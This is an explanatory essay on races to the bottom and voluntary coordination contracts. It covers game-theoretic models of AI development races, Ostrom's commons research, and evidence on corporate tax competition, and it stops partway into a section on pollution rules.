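# Voluntary coordination contracts and polycentric governance as answers to races to the bottom

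## What a race to the bottom is, and what a voluntary contract could change

A race to the bottom is competition in which each actor lowers a standard to keep up with its rivals, leaving all of them worse off than if they had all kept it. People use the phrase for governments that cut taxes or weaken pollution rules to attract business, and for companies that cut safety tests short to reach the market first. The usual remedy is a law, but where nobody can pass or enforce one, the rivals may still be able to bind themselves. A voluntary coordination contract is an agreement that actors choose to join and that, once its conditions are met, binds them to act in a way that would put any one of them at a disadvantage if it acted alone. Such agreements are often part of polycentric governance, in which several partly independent centres of authority make decisions and take account of one another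 under shared rules.

Ice hockey is a small example of such a race. In the 1960s the National Hockey League allowed helmets but did not require them, and most players went without. After a stick badly injured the head of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins, *Newsweek* asked why so few players wore them. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), by the economist Thomas Schelling, opens with the magazine's answer, which was that some players were vain, some feared ridicule, and many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. Yet most players said in secret ballots that the league should make helmets compulsory, according to the journalist James Surowiecki, whom Ariely quotes in *N.H.L and fuel-economy*. Going without a helmet gave a player slightly better peripheral vision and made him look fearless. When every player does it, none gains an advantage over the others,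 and all of them still risk head injuries.

Vanity would keep players from wearing helmets even without a rival to beat, so competition was only part of the reason they went bareheaded. The ballots are better evidence of a race, because they separate what players did from what they wanted everyone to do. A column in the Taipei Times (2005) applied the same reasoning to wages. A worker who takes a risky job at $1,000 over a safer one at $900 seems to value the extra safety at less than $100, but he may be in the same position as the bareheaded player, and the rules he supports may be a better guide to what he values. Helmet use eventually rose from almost nil to almost universal. Wise and Scott's model of the change included both the influence of fellow players and a mandate, so the rule may not explain the whole increase.

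Economists would call the helmet example a collective action problem, in which what is best for each actor separately is worse for all of them together. The problem arises from an externality, an effect of one person's choice on somebody else who has no say in it. Here, a player who goes without a helmet gains an advantage at his opponent's expense. A free rider is an actor who benefits from others' restraint or payment without contributing.

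### Two firms

Suppose two firms are developing the same kind of product. Each can be careful and finish its safety tests, or hasty and sell before the tests end. If both are careful, each earns 3. If both are hasty, each earns 1, since neither gets ahead and accidents cost them both. If only one is hasty, it takes the market and earns 4, while its careful rival earns 0.

If its rival is careful, a firm gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If its rival rushes, the firm gets 1 by rushing and 0 by being careful. Rushing is better by one unit in both cases, so game theorists call it the dominant choice. The same is true for the rival, so both firms rush and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to joint defection. EconPort,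 an economics teaching site, gives the helmet example the same structure, with two teams instead of two firms.

Suppose the reward for lone haste falls from 4 to 2, perhaps because customers distrust an untested product when they know a tested one is coming. A firm that expects its rival to be careful now does better by being careful too, earning 3 instead of 2. A firm that expects its rival to be hasty still does better by being hasty, earning 1 instead of 0. This game is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only together but may each leave to chase a hare. Restraint pays if the other firm is also restrained, so the obstacle is doubt about what the other firm will do.

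Let *p* be the probability a firm assigns to its rival being careful. With these payoffs, care yields 3*p* on average and haste yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so care is the better choice only if *p* is above one half. A firm that puts the chance at 40 per cent will rush, even though it would much rather both took care, and its rival may be rushing for the same reason.

If the firms are in a stag hunt, reassurance may be enough, and they could provide it by letting each other's engineers watch the tests. In a prisoner's dilemma, a firm that knows its rival will be careful still earns more by rushing. Changing the payoffs would help, and the firms can do this themselves. Suppose the reward for lone haste is 4 again, and both firms sign a contract that fines a hasty firm 2. Lone haste now earns 2, less than the 3 from joint care. Haste against a hasty rival earns −1, less than the 0 from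 being the only careful firm. Care is therefore each firm's best choice whatever the other does, so neither has to pay the fine.

| One firm's payoff | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 3 | 0 |
| Haste, prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 |
| Haste, stag hunt | 2 | 1 |
| Haste, prisoner's dilemma with a fine of 2 | 2 | −1 |

The stag hunt and the fined game look the same when the rival is careful. They differ in the right-hand column, where the rival rushes. In the stag hunt, a firm that expects this still protects itself by rushing, but under the contract it does better to be careful. Any fine above 1 would have been enough, because rushing never gains a firm more than 1.

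### Four jobs

That arithmetic assumed that both firms had signed, that they agreed on what "hasty" meant, that somebody would notice haste, and that the guilty firm would pay. An agreement has to attract enough parties, set the terms, detect breaches and penalize them, and it can fail at any one of these even if it does the others well.

If the contract binds each firm from the moment it signs, neither firm wants to go first. A lone signatory would take care, to avoid the fine, and earn 0 while its rival earned 4. Making the contract bind only when both have signed removes this risk. A firm then earns 3 instead of 1 by signing if its rival also signs, and earns 1 either way if its rival refuses. This condition is easy to write for two firms but harder for twenty. If all must sign, any one firm can block the contract, while a rule that only most must sign gives each firm a reason to stay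 out and let the others sign.

The contract has to define "careful" as something an outsider can check, such as a minimum number of weeks of testing. If the minimum is too low, the contract protects nobody. If the contract covers the wrong thing, the firms will compete on whatever it leaves out.

A larger penalty can partly make up for weaker detection. If a hasty firm has a chance *q* of being exposed and the penalty is 2, it expects to pay 2*q*. That must exceed the gain of 1, so the contract works only if it exposes more than half of all breaches. With a fine of 10, it would need to expose just over one in ten. But someone has to be able to collect the fine, and a firm whose unsafe product has just failed may have no money left to pay it.

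One fishery managed all of this without a regulator on the water. The political economist Elinor Ostrom (1990), in *Reflections on the Commons*, the opening chapter of her book *Governing the Commons*, describes the roughly 100 inshore fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, who in the early 1970s were fighting, sometimes violently, over the best spots. After more than a decade of trial and error they arrived at a rotation:

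- Each September they list every licensed fisher, whether or not he belongs to the local cooperative, and every usable site, spaced so that one net does not block the next.
- They draw lots for their starting sites.
- Each day until January every fisher moves one site east, and after January one site west, which gives all of them an equal chance at the migrating fish.

A fisher whose turn it is at a good site arrives early, so he catches any trespasser himself, and the others back him because their own turns are coming. The fishers have settled the few breaches by talking at the coffeehouse. They were lucky that anyone who cheated did so in plain view of the person being cheated, an advantage that two firms testing products in private don't have.

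### The case for an outside ruler

Most writers on these problems have wanted an authority above the parties. Thomas Hobbes argued that people in a state of nature seek their own good and end up fighting one another. His answer was a sovereign, the Leviathan, with the power to punish them all. The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the argument its modern form in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), using the example of a pasture open to everyone. A herder who adds an animal gets all the benefit but bears only a share of the damage from overgrazing, so every herder keeps adding animals until the pasture fails.

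Hardin's remedy was coercion, though in the 1968 essay he wanted it to be "mutually agreed upon", a phrase that fits two firms signing up to a fine fairly well. Ten years later he wrote more bluntly that people could avoid ruin only if they answered to "a coercive force outside their individual psyches".

Ostrom illustrated the problem with two herders who share a pasture. Each earns 10 if both limit their herds and nothing if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, he earns 11 and the other loses 1. An authority that fines every overgrazer 2 and never makes a mistake solves the problem, because overgrazing alone then earns only 9. But if the authority judges correctly only 70 per cent of the time, it misses three in ten overgrazers and fines three in ten innocent herders. A herder whose neighbour limits his herd can then expect 9.4 if he does the same and 9.6 if he overgrazes. Both therefore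 overgraze, and each can expect to lose 1.4, which is worse than having no authority at all. The authority helps only if it is right more than 75 per cent of the time.

The threshold is the same for the two firms, because haste also gains them 1 and the fine is also 2. A private enforcer who erred as often as Ostrom's authority would fail in the same way. Her example is an argument for good information, and it counts against governments only where they know less than the people they govern.

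A ruler is of little use in that situation, and in others there is no ruler. The rivals may be governments, or companies under different governments, each of which is afraid of handicapping its own companies. In other cases a law exists but may be out of date. Hardin, writing about factory owners who pollute the stream running past their doors, remarked that the law was "always behind the times".

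### The voluntary tradition

Ostrom replied to Hardin that the herders could write the contract themselves. In her version, they negotiate before any animals go onto the meadow, nothing binds them unless they all agree, and they share the cost of an enforcer they choose. Since agreement is worth 10 to each herder, they will sign as long as each one's share of that cost is below 10. (For the two firms, the limit is 2, the difference between 3 and 1.) A herder who dislikes a proposal can refuse it and be no worse off than before. The herders also know the meadow and watch each other anyway, while an agency has to hire inspectors and then make sure they work.

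She called this "no panacea". The herders may misjudge how many animals the meadow can feed, their own monitoring may fail, and the enforcer may not enforce the agreement. Her model also has only two herders, which makes unanimous agreement easy. She used it to show that there was an option most policy writers had ignored. In her field studies, she went on to find outcomes that were, in the words of the Nobel Prize committee's background paper for her 2009 award, "often better than predicted by standard theories".

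Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the best-known account of free riding, argues that self-interested people will not serve their common interest unless the group is quite small or there is coercion "or some other special device". A voluntary contract is one such device. Olson thought the question was open for medium-sized groups, where, on Ostrom's reading, he believed the outcome depended on how noticeable each member's actions were.

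*Gaming the Future* (Duettmann, 2024), the revised edition of a book Allison Duettmann wrote with Mark S. Miller and Christine Peterson, makes a broader case for voluntary arrangements. It defines an interaction as voluntary if each party is free to refuse it. People mostly consent to what they expect to benefit them, so voluntary dealings tend towards outcomes that economists call Pareto-preferred, in which somebody gains and nobody loses. The chapter on voluntary cooperation, *2. Skim the Manual* (Duettmann, 2025), adds that the habit of dealing voluntarily is a focal point, which people converge on because each expects the others to, as two armies may settle on a river as their border. Every exception weakens that expectation, and if it disappears, the parties can fall into what Duettmann calls a Hobbesian trap, where each strikes first because it expects the other to. In the terms used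 above, this is a stag hunt in which *p* has dropped too low.

The chapter also recommends subsidiarity, the principle that a decision belongs to the lowest level able to make it effectively, and it stresses the importance of binding promises. In one example, a company cannot credibly promise its engineers that it won't cancel their project, because management can always change its mind. Releasing the code as open source solves this problem, because the engineers can leave and continue the work elsewhere. Talented people will then put more into the project, so the company benefits from giving up some of its power.

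The two-firm prisoner's dilemma is awkward for the general argument, though, because both firms choose freely and still end up with 1 each. Duettmann accepts that freedom to refuse does not produce cooperation by itself, and that it is "extraordinarily difficult" to help large numbers of people find each other, bargain and enforce a deal. She still argues that an unsolved problem is often better than a forced solution, which may destroy institutions whose value nobody had understood. That seems right for her example of American colleges that compete on prestige whether or not they teach anything, because people can keep experimenting with alternatives for decades. Her argument is much less persuasive for a race that could end in irreversible damage, or one that harms people who were never asked to sign.

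Commenting on Duettmann's chapter, Nathan Helm-Burger suggested that voluntary contracts with decentralized enforcement might be the best hope of escaping races of that kind. He thought AI could help design such contracts and explain them to enormous numbers of people. He saw the weak point as how quickly everyone would have to adopt them.

### Contract, pledge and law

A bare pledge is a statement of what somebody intends to do, and AI developers have published many about safety. It does not change the payoffs. If both firms promised to be careful, each would still gain 1 in the prisoner's dilemma by breaking its word, unless customers or staff punished it. A pledge can help more in the stag hunt, because it only has to raise the other firm's confidence above one half.

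A contract changes the payoffs, but only for those who sign it. It usually also needs the backing of an authority, such as a court or an arbitrator the parties have agreed to obey. Even the Alanya fishers filed their signed list with the mayor and the local gendarme each year, and national legislation gave their cooperative authority over local arrangements.

A law binds people whether or not they agreed to it, while a contract binds only those who sign it. The rules of a sports league fall somewhere in between, since the clubs choose to belong but the rules also bind players who had no vote on them. If two firms sign a contract to be more careful, a third firm that never signed can go on being hasty, and it will earn more from its haste the more careful the other two are.

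## Models of a race in which speed is bought with safety

The two-firm game starts from assumed payoffs, so it cannot show how dangerous a race will be or whether a third competitor would make it worse. Since 2013, researchers have built models that derive the payoffs from the race itself by assuming that safety precautions slow competitors down. Most of these models describe companies or countries racing to build a powerful AI system, though the mathematics would fit any technology in which finishing first is worth a lot.

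### Capability minus safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the simplest of them. It has these parts:

- There are *n* teams trying to build the first AI.
- Each team has a capability *c*, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and *µ* with equal likelihood.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins.
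- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* is the enmity between teams. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The larger *µ* is, the more ability matters compared with cutting corners. If *µ* is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains one point, while ability can separate the teams by as many as ten. If *µ* is close to 0, cutting corners decides the race.

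Suppose two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1 start at the same safety level *s*, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. If one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*. Winning is worth *s* more to it than losing, so its expected payoff rises by *sε*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of *ε*, which reduces its expected payoff by *ε*/2. The gain is larger than this loss whenever *s* is above one half.

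So both teams keep cutting safety until *s* is one half. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no one can gain by changing only their own choice. The chance of disaster is now 50 per cent, and neither team is more likely to win than at the start. Each team now expects a payoff of 1/4, instead of the 1/2 it could have expected if both had stayed fully safe.

In general, the teams settle at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at full safety if *µ* is at least *en*. The risk rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them, and falls as ability matters more.

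Teams choose differently when they know more. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), which is *x*/2 for the two teams above. The most capable team possible then chooses a safety level of one half, and weaker teams choose less. If every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety level depends on its margin over the runner-up. The runner-up can win only by setting its safety below the leader's by more than that margin, which is no longer worthwhile once the leader has lowered its safety to the margin divided by *e*. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster.

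Putting numbers into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with *µ* = 1, gives these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. The effect of extra teams is less regular than the table suggests, and they can lower the risk. If each team knows its own capability and capability matters a great deal, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With *µ* = 5 and enmity 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

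The information in this model concerns how able the teams are, and a team that learns it has no later chance to respond to what its rivals do. Information about whether a rival is keeping its precautions is different, so the model does not show that rivals should keep everything secret from each other. Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that an agreement needs. Still, their result suggests being careful about what an agreement discloses, since a leader that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to take more risks.

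### When haste pays everyone in the race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds using evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whichever strategy is earning more instead of calculating the best one. A careful firm needs *W* rounds to reach a prize *B*. A hasty firm moves *s* times as fast (*s* > 1), but if it skips safety throughout, it loses everything with probability *p*. Firms also earn a smaller benefit *b* each round from selling intermediate products, and safety costs *c* a round. In any round, others may catch a hasty firm and refuse its product for that round. Firms can be always safe, always hasty, or conditionally safe, starting safe and then copying the rival's last move.

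If the prize is large and near, *b* and *c* hardly matter. Suppose *B* is 10,000, *W* is 100 and *s* is 1.5. Two safe firms share the prize and earn 50 a round each. A hasty firm facing a safe one takes the whole prize in two thirds of the time, which comes to 150 a round before allowing for disaster, and two hasty firms earn 75 each. Multiplying the hasty payoffs by the chance of avoiding disaster gives:

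| Payoff per round | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.7 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, rival safe | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Safe, rival hasty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hasty, rival safe | 120 | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Hasty, rival hasty | 60 | 30 | 22.5 | 7.5 |

The firms do better both being safe than both being hasty when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, which is 0.33 here. But copying leads them to safety only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 0.78. Above that level, safety is the better choice against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or hasty.

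- Above 0.78, safety wins unaided. Han and colleagues call this the compliance zone.
- Between 0.33 and 0.78 is the dilemma zone, where the firms would be better off safe but drift into haste.
- Below 0.33 is the innovation zone, where haste pays the firms better even when all of them are hasty.

The dilemma zone contains both of the games described earlier. The race is a prisoner's dilemma at *p* = 0.6 and a stag hunt at 0.7, with the change at 1 − 1/(2*s*), or 0.67. At 0.7, a firm would have to be at least 82 per cent sure that its rival will play safe for playing safe to be its own better choice. At 0.9, in the compliance zone, 18 per cent is enough. Reassurance might therefore persuade firms near the top of the dilemma zone to play safe, while those lower down need different payoffs.

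Adding competitors raises the upper threshold, because a single hasty team can beat any number of careful ones, but it doesn't change the lower threshold. With five teams, the upper threshold rises from 0.78 to 0.94, which eliminates most of the compliance zone.

A blanket penalty can do harm. In the first column of the table, where *p* = 0.2, a regulator who stops both firms from rushing cuts their earnings from 60 to 50. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, describe the same problem when firms punish each other. If punishment costs the punisher little and hurts the punished firm a lot, it suppresses rushing in the innovation zone too. Punishing only in the dilemma zone requires knowing both *s* and *p*, which are hard to estimate early in a technology's life. Han and colleagues therefore propose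 punishing only firms that chose to promise safety and then broke the promise.

If the prize is very distant, speed stops mattering and the problem can reverse, with caution leaving the firms poorer as a group. With *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and no chance of getting caught, this happens when *p* is between 0.25 and 0.5. The firms as a group earn more from haste whenever *p* is below 0.5, but conditionally safe firms can hold off haste once *p* is above 0.25.

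These results count only what the racers earn. Han and colleagues also tested a version in which a disaster hits the careful rival too, and for a near prize the thresholds stayed the same. But neither version includes damage to anyone outside the race. If customers or bystanders were harmed, some of the innovation zone would be good for the firms and bad for everybody else. That possibility considerably weakens the case against penalties. A contract among the racers would also be least likely to help in that part of the zone, because none of them would want one.

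### Five ways to make care pay

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, started from a two-firm table like the one in the previous section and identified five factors that would make an AI company more likely to be careful. One is trust, the probability *p* that a firm assigns to its rival being careful. Each of the other four corresponds to one of the payoffs in the table.

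In the original prisoner's dilemma, joint care paid 3, lone haste 4, joint haste 1 and lone care 0. Changing one number at a time gives:

| Factor | Change | When care is the better choice |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | Never, since haste always pays 1 more |
| Shared upside | Joint care pays 5 instead of 3 | If *p* is above one half |
| Low exposure | Lone care pays 2 instead of 0 | If *p* is below one half |
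| Low advantage | Lone haste pays 2 instead of 4 | If *p* is above one half |
| Shared downside | Joint haste pays −1 instead of 1 | If *p* is below one half |

The third and fifth rows are awkward because protecting a lone careful firm, or sharply lowering the payoff when both rush, gives each firm a reason to be careful only if it expects the other to rush. Each would therefore like the other to be the careful one. Askell and colleagues mention such games in footnotes because more trust makes a firm less inclined to cooperate in them. The factors are more dependable in combination. Liability for accidents, for instance, lowers the payoff from rushing whether or not the rival also rushes. Askell and colleagues think such pressure is the most likely reason that drug companies, which also gain a lot by reaching the market early, have not raced to the bottom on safety.

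Trust matters more when companies deal with each other repeatedly. A company can build trust by being careful early on, and the prospect of retaliation reduces what it would gain by cheating. Askell and colleagues add that distrust also reinforces itself. They admit that their table makes cooperation look simpler than it is. A company can invest somewhat less in safety than it promised, perhaps without realizing it, and its rival may be unable to tell whether it broke the agreement.

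### Races that nobody wins

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no finish line. At every moment, each of two firms chooses how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). The safety threshold, the level of capability that existing safety research can handle, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits, and the chance of this per unit of time is called the hazard. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. "Pacing" means staying level with the safety threshold.

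Suppose *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 1/2, and the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. When both firms race instead of pacing, each adds capability faster by 1 − *g*, and each unit is worth *α* − *β* to it after subtracting the effect of the rival's progress. Each firm therefore gains (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) = 0.5 before counting the hazard. If the hazard is below 0.5, the firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, and no lasting pacing from a level start is stable. If the hazard is above (1 − *g*)*α* = 1, a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never slows, so constant racing is not stable. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and what each firm does depends on what it expects of the other.

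Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with a firm that has a small lead, using a hazard that rises with distance but is equivalent to a constant 0.9. If its rival will race whatever happens, the leader gets 0.3396 by slowing down first and 0.3448 by racing at once, so it races, though the difference is tiny. If the rival would instead slow down after catching up, the leader would do better to pace.

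Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. With *g* at 3/4, the two cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, so a hazard of 0.4, which had allowed only racing, now allows both racing and pacing. But this model also has a point of no return. If safety research is already far behind, the leader would lose too much growth and face too much risk of disaster while waiting for it to catch up, so the leader keeps racing even though its rival would be willing to pace. An agreement reached late may therefore be unable to sustain pacing.

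Secrecy has the opposite effect here from the one Armstrong and colleagues found. When each firm's internal models become visible only after a delay, pacing in the middle range survives only if the delay is shorter than some limit, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices. The results differ because these firms can watch each other and respond, while the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once. Parties to an agreement that lasts for years are much more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms.

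Transparency can still backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) presents a companion model in which firms can stop but never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends by a definite point. If detection is very slow, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Somewhat faster detection tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first. When firms have only moderate trust in each other's rationality, faster detection can therefore prevent an early stop, and only still faster detection makes one possible again.

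Other recent models disagree about whether fear of the disaster restrains anyone. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it does not, however large the disaster is. If a firm expects to suffer the same catastrophe whether it or its rival goes first, the loss is the same either way and doesn't affect its choice. Fudenberg and Koh's firms do respond to danger, since slowing down can lower the chance of disaster, especially if the rival slows down too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers two countries that are unsure which of them would win and how much winning would be worth, and argues that self-interest could lead both to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. These models leave open a factual question for anyone deciding whether to sign, namely whether their own restraint would make the disaster less likely or only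 change who causes it.

### How far the assumptions hold

A race does not need a single winner. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may be a perpetual effort to stay ahead, and that latecomers in many industries do better than pioneers by learning from them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, there is no common final prize, yet firms still race when the hazard is low. The winner-takes-all assumption does make the temptation to rush stronger. In the table from Han and colleagues' model, a safe firm with a hasty rival gets nothing, and it would have less reason to rush if it could still earn a decent return in second place.

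The assumption that safety trades for speed at a fixed rate is more doubtful. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount, and in *To regulate or not*, the unsafe firm is faster throughout. Han and colleagues concede that unsafe conduct, if discovered, might lengthen the whole race by damaging public trust. Safety work can also make a product easier to sell. Where it does, being careful puts a company at less of a disadvantage than these models assume, and there are fewer conditions under which the company needs a contract to be careful.

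Nobody knows the true risk, either, though Armstrong and colleagues' model assumes that every team knows exactly how dangerous its choice is. If one firm in Han and colleagues' race believes *p* is 0.6, it sees a prisoner's dilemma and wants a contract. If the other believes *p* is 0.2, it thinks both firms gain from haste and has no reason to sign. Such disagreement seems at least as serious an obstacle as greed, and no penalty clause removes it, because the sceptical firm can refuse to join.

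These models also assume that a company acts as a single agent with one aim, usually profit. Askell and colleagues don't believe this, but use it as a sort of worst case, since staff and investors who dislike causing harm will mostly push towards care. People can also act less safely than the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Early habits, the opponent's conduct and the fear of falling behind contributed to unsafe choices, which the players' taste for risk alone could not explain. Laboratory players are not company boards, but the finding suggests that a firm may abandon its precautions because it is losing, even where the payoffs would justify keeping them. Language models are a poor substitute for human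 players. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), they followed more extreme policies than people do in a race of this type.

### What a contract would have to change

In Armstrong and colleagues' race, the contract could reduce how much the teams mind losing. If two bitter rivals agree that the winner will give the loser a third of the prize, losing is worth half as much as winning, so *e* falls from 1 to 0.5. With *µ* = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, this lowers the risk of disaster from 50 per cent to zero. If the rivals know their capabilities, sharing helps much less, and they would also need to agree on a minimum level of safety. Merging teams would also lower the risk, and Armstrong and colleagues considered it the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams.

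In Han and colleagues' model, at *p* = 0.6, a hasty firm earns 10 more than a safe one when its rival is safe, and 30 more when its rival is hasty. An expected fine of just over 10 a round therefore makes safety worthwhile for a firm that expects its rival to be safe, but a firm that expects its rival to be hasty needs a fine above 30. Askell and colleagues' table supports a similar design, in which the contract has to reduce the reward for being the only hasty firm and protect a firm that is the only careful one. Fining the hasty rival does not protect the careful firm unless the careful firm receives the money.

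For Fudenberg and Koh's firms in the middle range, the threat of returning to the race is a sufficient penalty, and the contract shortens the time before each firm learns what the other has built. Below the lower cutoff, the threat fails because the firms prefer to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into impatience, the contest with rivals, and the hazard that falls on others. Firms can bargain with each other over the contest and the danger they pose to one another. They have no comparable reason to bargain over the danger to people outside the agreement, who would have to join the negotiations or rely on a law.

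## Whether races to the bottom happen: taxes, pollution rules and company law

Models of a race to the bottom assume that a competitor gains by lowering a standard and that its rivals respond. Governments that compete for companies are a good test of these assumptions, because decades of their tax rates and regulations are on public record. Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, surveyed the research on labour law, the environment, company law and finance. They wrote that a race occurs only if firms move across borders because of differences in regulation and governments write their rules to influence those moves. They concluded that the two conditions are rarely both met. Where rules did become more alike, the cause was more often imitation or a deliberate decision to harmonize them than a race.

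Their survey did not cover corporate tax, where the evidence for a race is probably strongest.

### Corporate tax

The statutory corporate tax rate is the percentage that the law sets before any deductions. Its worldwide average fell from 40.18 per cent in 1980 to 23.58 per cent in 2025, according to the Tax Foundation (2025), a US think tank. Most of the fall seems to be over. *Corporate Tax Statistics 2025* (2025), from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, covers a different set of jurisdictions and gives averages of 28.0 per cent in 2000, 21.7 per cent in 2019 and 21.2 per cent in 2025. Rates still vary widely. Of the 145 jurisdictions in the OECD data for 2025, 26 had a rate of 30 per cent or more, while 11 had a zero rate or no corporate tax.

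Tax rates could have fallen because governments were racing or because they were all acting on the same economic ideas. Researchers therefore estimate a reaction function, an equation that relates one country's rate to other countries' rates and to its own circumstances. *Do countries compete over corporate tax rates?* (Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano, 2008) estimates this function for 21 OECD countries from 1982 to 1999. It separates competition over the statutory rate, which affects where a multinational reports its profits, from competition over the effective marginal rate, the tax on a little extra investment after deductions. It finds that governments competed over both. When the average statutory rate elsewhere fell by one percentage point, a government cut its own by about 0.7 points.

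Because that response is less than one for one, rates eventually stop falling. Suppose every government sets its rate at 9 points plus 0.7 times the average elsewhere. They all settle at 30 per cent. If capital becomes easier to move and the 9 drops to 8, they settle at 26.7 per cent, 3.3 points lower. The size of the response is uncertain. Estimates that weight countries by the investment flowing between them are less than half as large, and with a response of 0.35 the same one-point drop would lower rates by only about 1.5 points.

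One of the two main rival explanations for these results is the common trend already mentioned. It is hard to rule out because the average of other countries' tax rates is much the same for every country. Devereux and Loretz's (2012) review, *What do we know about corporate tax competition?*, describes how Overesch and Rincke gave nearby countries more weight, which let them control for shocks that hit every country in the same year. They found a long-run response very similar to the one Devereux and colleagues had found.

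The other rival explanation is yardstick competition, in which voters judge their government by comparing its taxes with those of neighbouring governments. This could happen even if companies and capital did not move. But Devereux and colleagues found that governments responded to each other only when they had no capital controls, and that removing those controls could explain almost all of the fall in the tax rates their model predicted. In an earlier draft, Devereux and colleagues (2002) also argued that corporate tax is too complicated, and too remote from voters' own tax bills, to matter much in elections. Competition for mobile business is therefore the more likely explanation.

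American states are an exception. Chirinko and Wilson, in *Tax Competition Among U.S. States*, studied 48 states from 1965 to 2006 and found that states tended to raise taxes on capital when others lowered them. Devereux and Loretz suggest that the difference may arise because state taxes interact with federal ones, or because Chirinko and Wilson allowed for delayed responses.

Small countries have the most to gain by cutting first. Suppose a small country taxes profits of 10 at 30 per cent and collects 3. If it halves the rate and this attracts another 20 of profit from abroad, it collects 4.5. If a large country with profits of 100 halved its rate and attracted the same 20, its revenue would fall from 30 to 18. Devereux and Loretz concluded that small countries seem to lead the competition, and that the small, low-tax countries that joined the European Union spurred it further. But *Does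 trade liberalization trigger tax competition?* (Exbrayat 2016), which used data on up to 26 OECD countries, found that governments adjust their rates towards those of more populous countries, so the order in which they move is still in dispute.

A race to the bottom also requires that governments end up worse off, and it is unclear whether they have. Average corporate tax revenue across 131 jurisdictions rose from 3.1 to 3.6 per cent of GDP in 2022, according to the OECD's *Corporate tax revenues rise as global corporate tax rates continue to stabilise* (2025). In low-income jurisdictions, revenue rose from 0.8 per cent of GDP in 2000 to 3.1 per cent in 2023, according to the OECD's *Corporate tax revenues remain elevated while tax rates stabilise* (2026). These figures rule out a collapse in revenue, but they don't show that competition was harmless, because revenue depends on profits as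 well as rates and nobody knows what tax rates governments would have set without competition.

Even when its statutory rate is stable, a government can compete by narrowing the tax base, the part of a company's profit that it taxes. *The Hidden Role of Tax Base Reforms* (2025), a study of multinationals' affiliates in the European Union, estimates that cuts in statutory rates lowered the average effective rate by 0.9 percentage points and changes to the base lowered it by another 0.6. The combined cost was €16 billion, or 3.5 per cent of the tax collected from those firms. An agreement that covered only the statutory rate would not have prevented two fifths of the decline in the effective rate. The global minimum tax, a later attempt at a remedy, instead sets a minimum for the effective rate.

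### Pollution rules

In 1969, debris on the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland caught fire and an oil blowout fouled the beaches of Santa Barbara. Many Americans took these events as signs that states would always be lax about pollution to attract business, which became a powerful argument for the federal environmental laws of the early 1970s (Graham 1998, *Environmental Protection & the States*).

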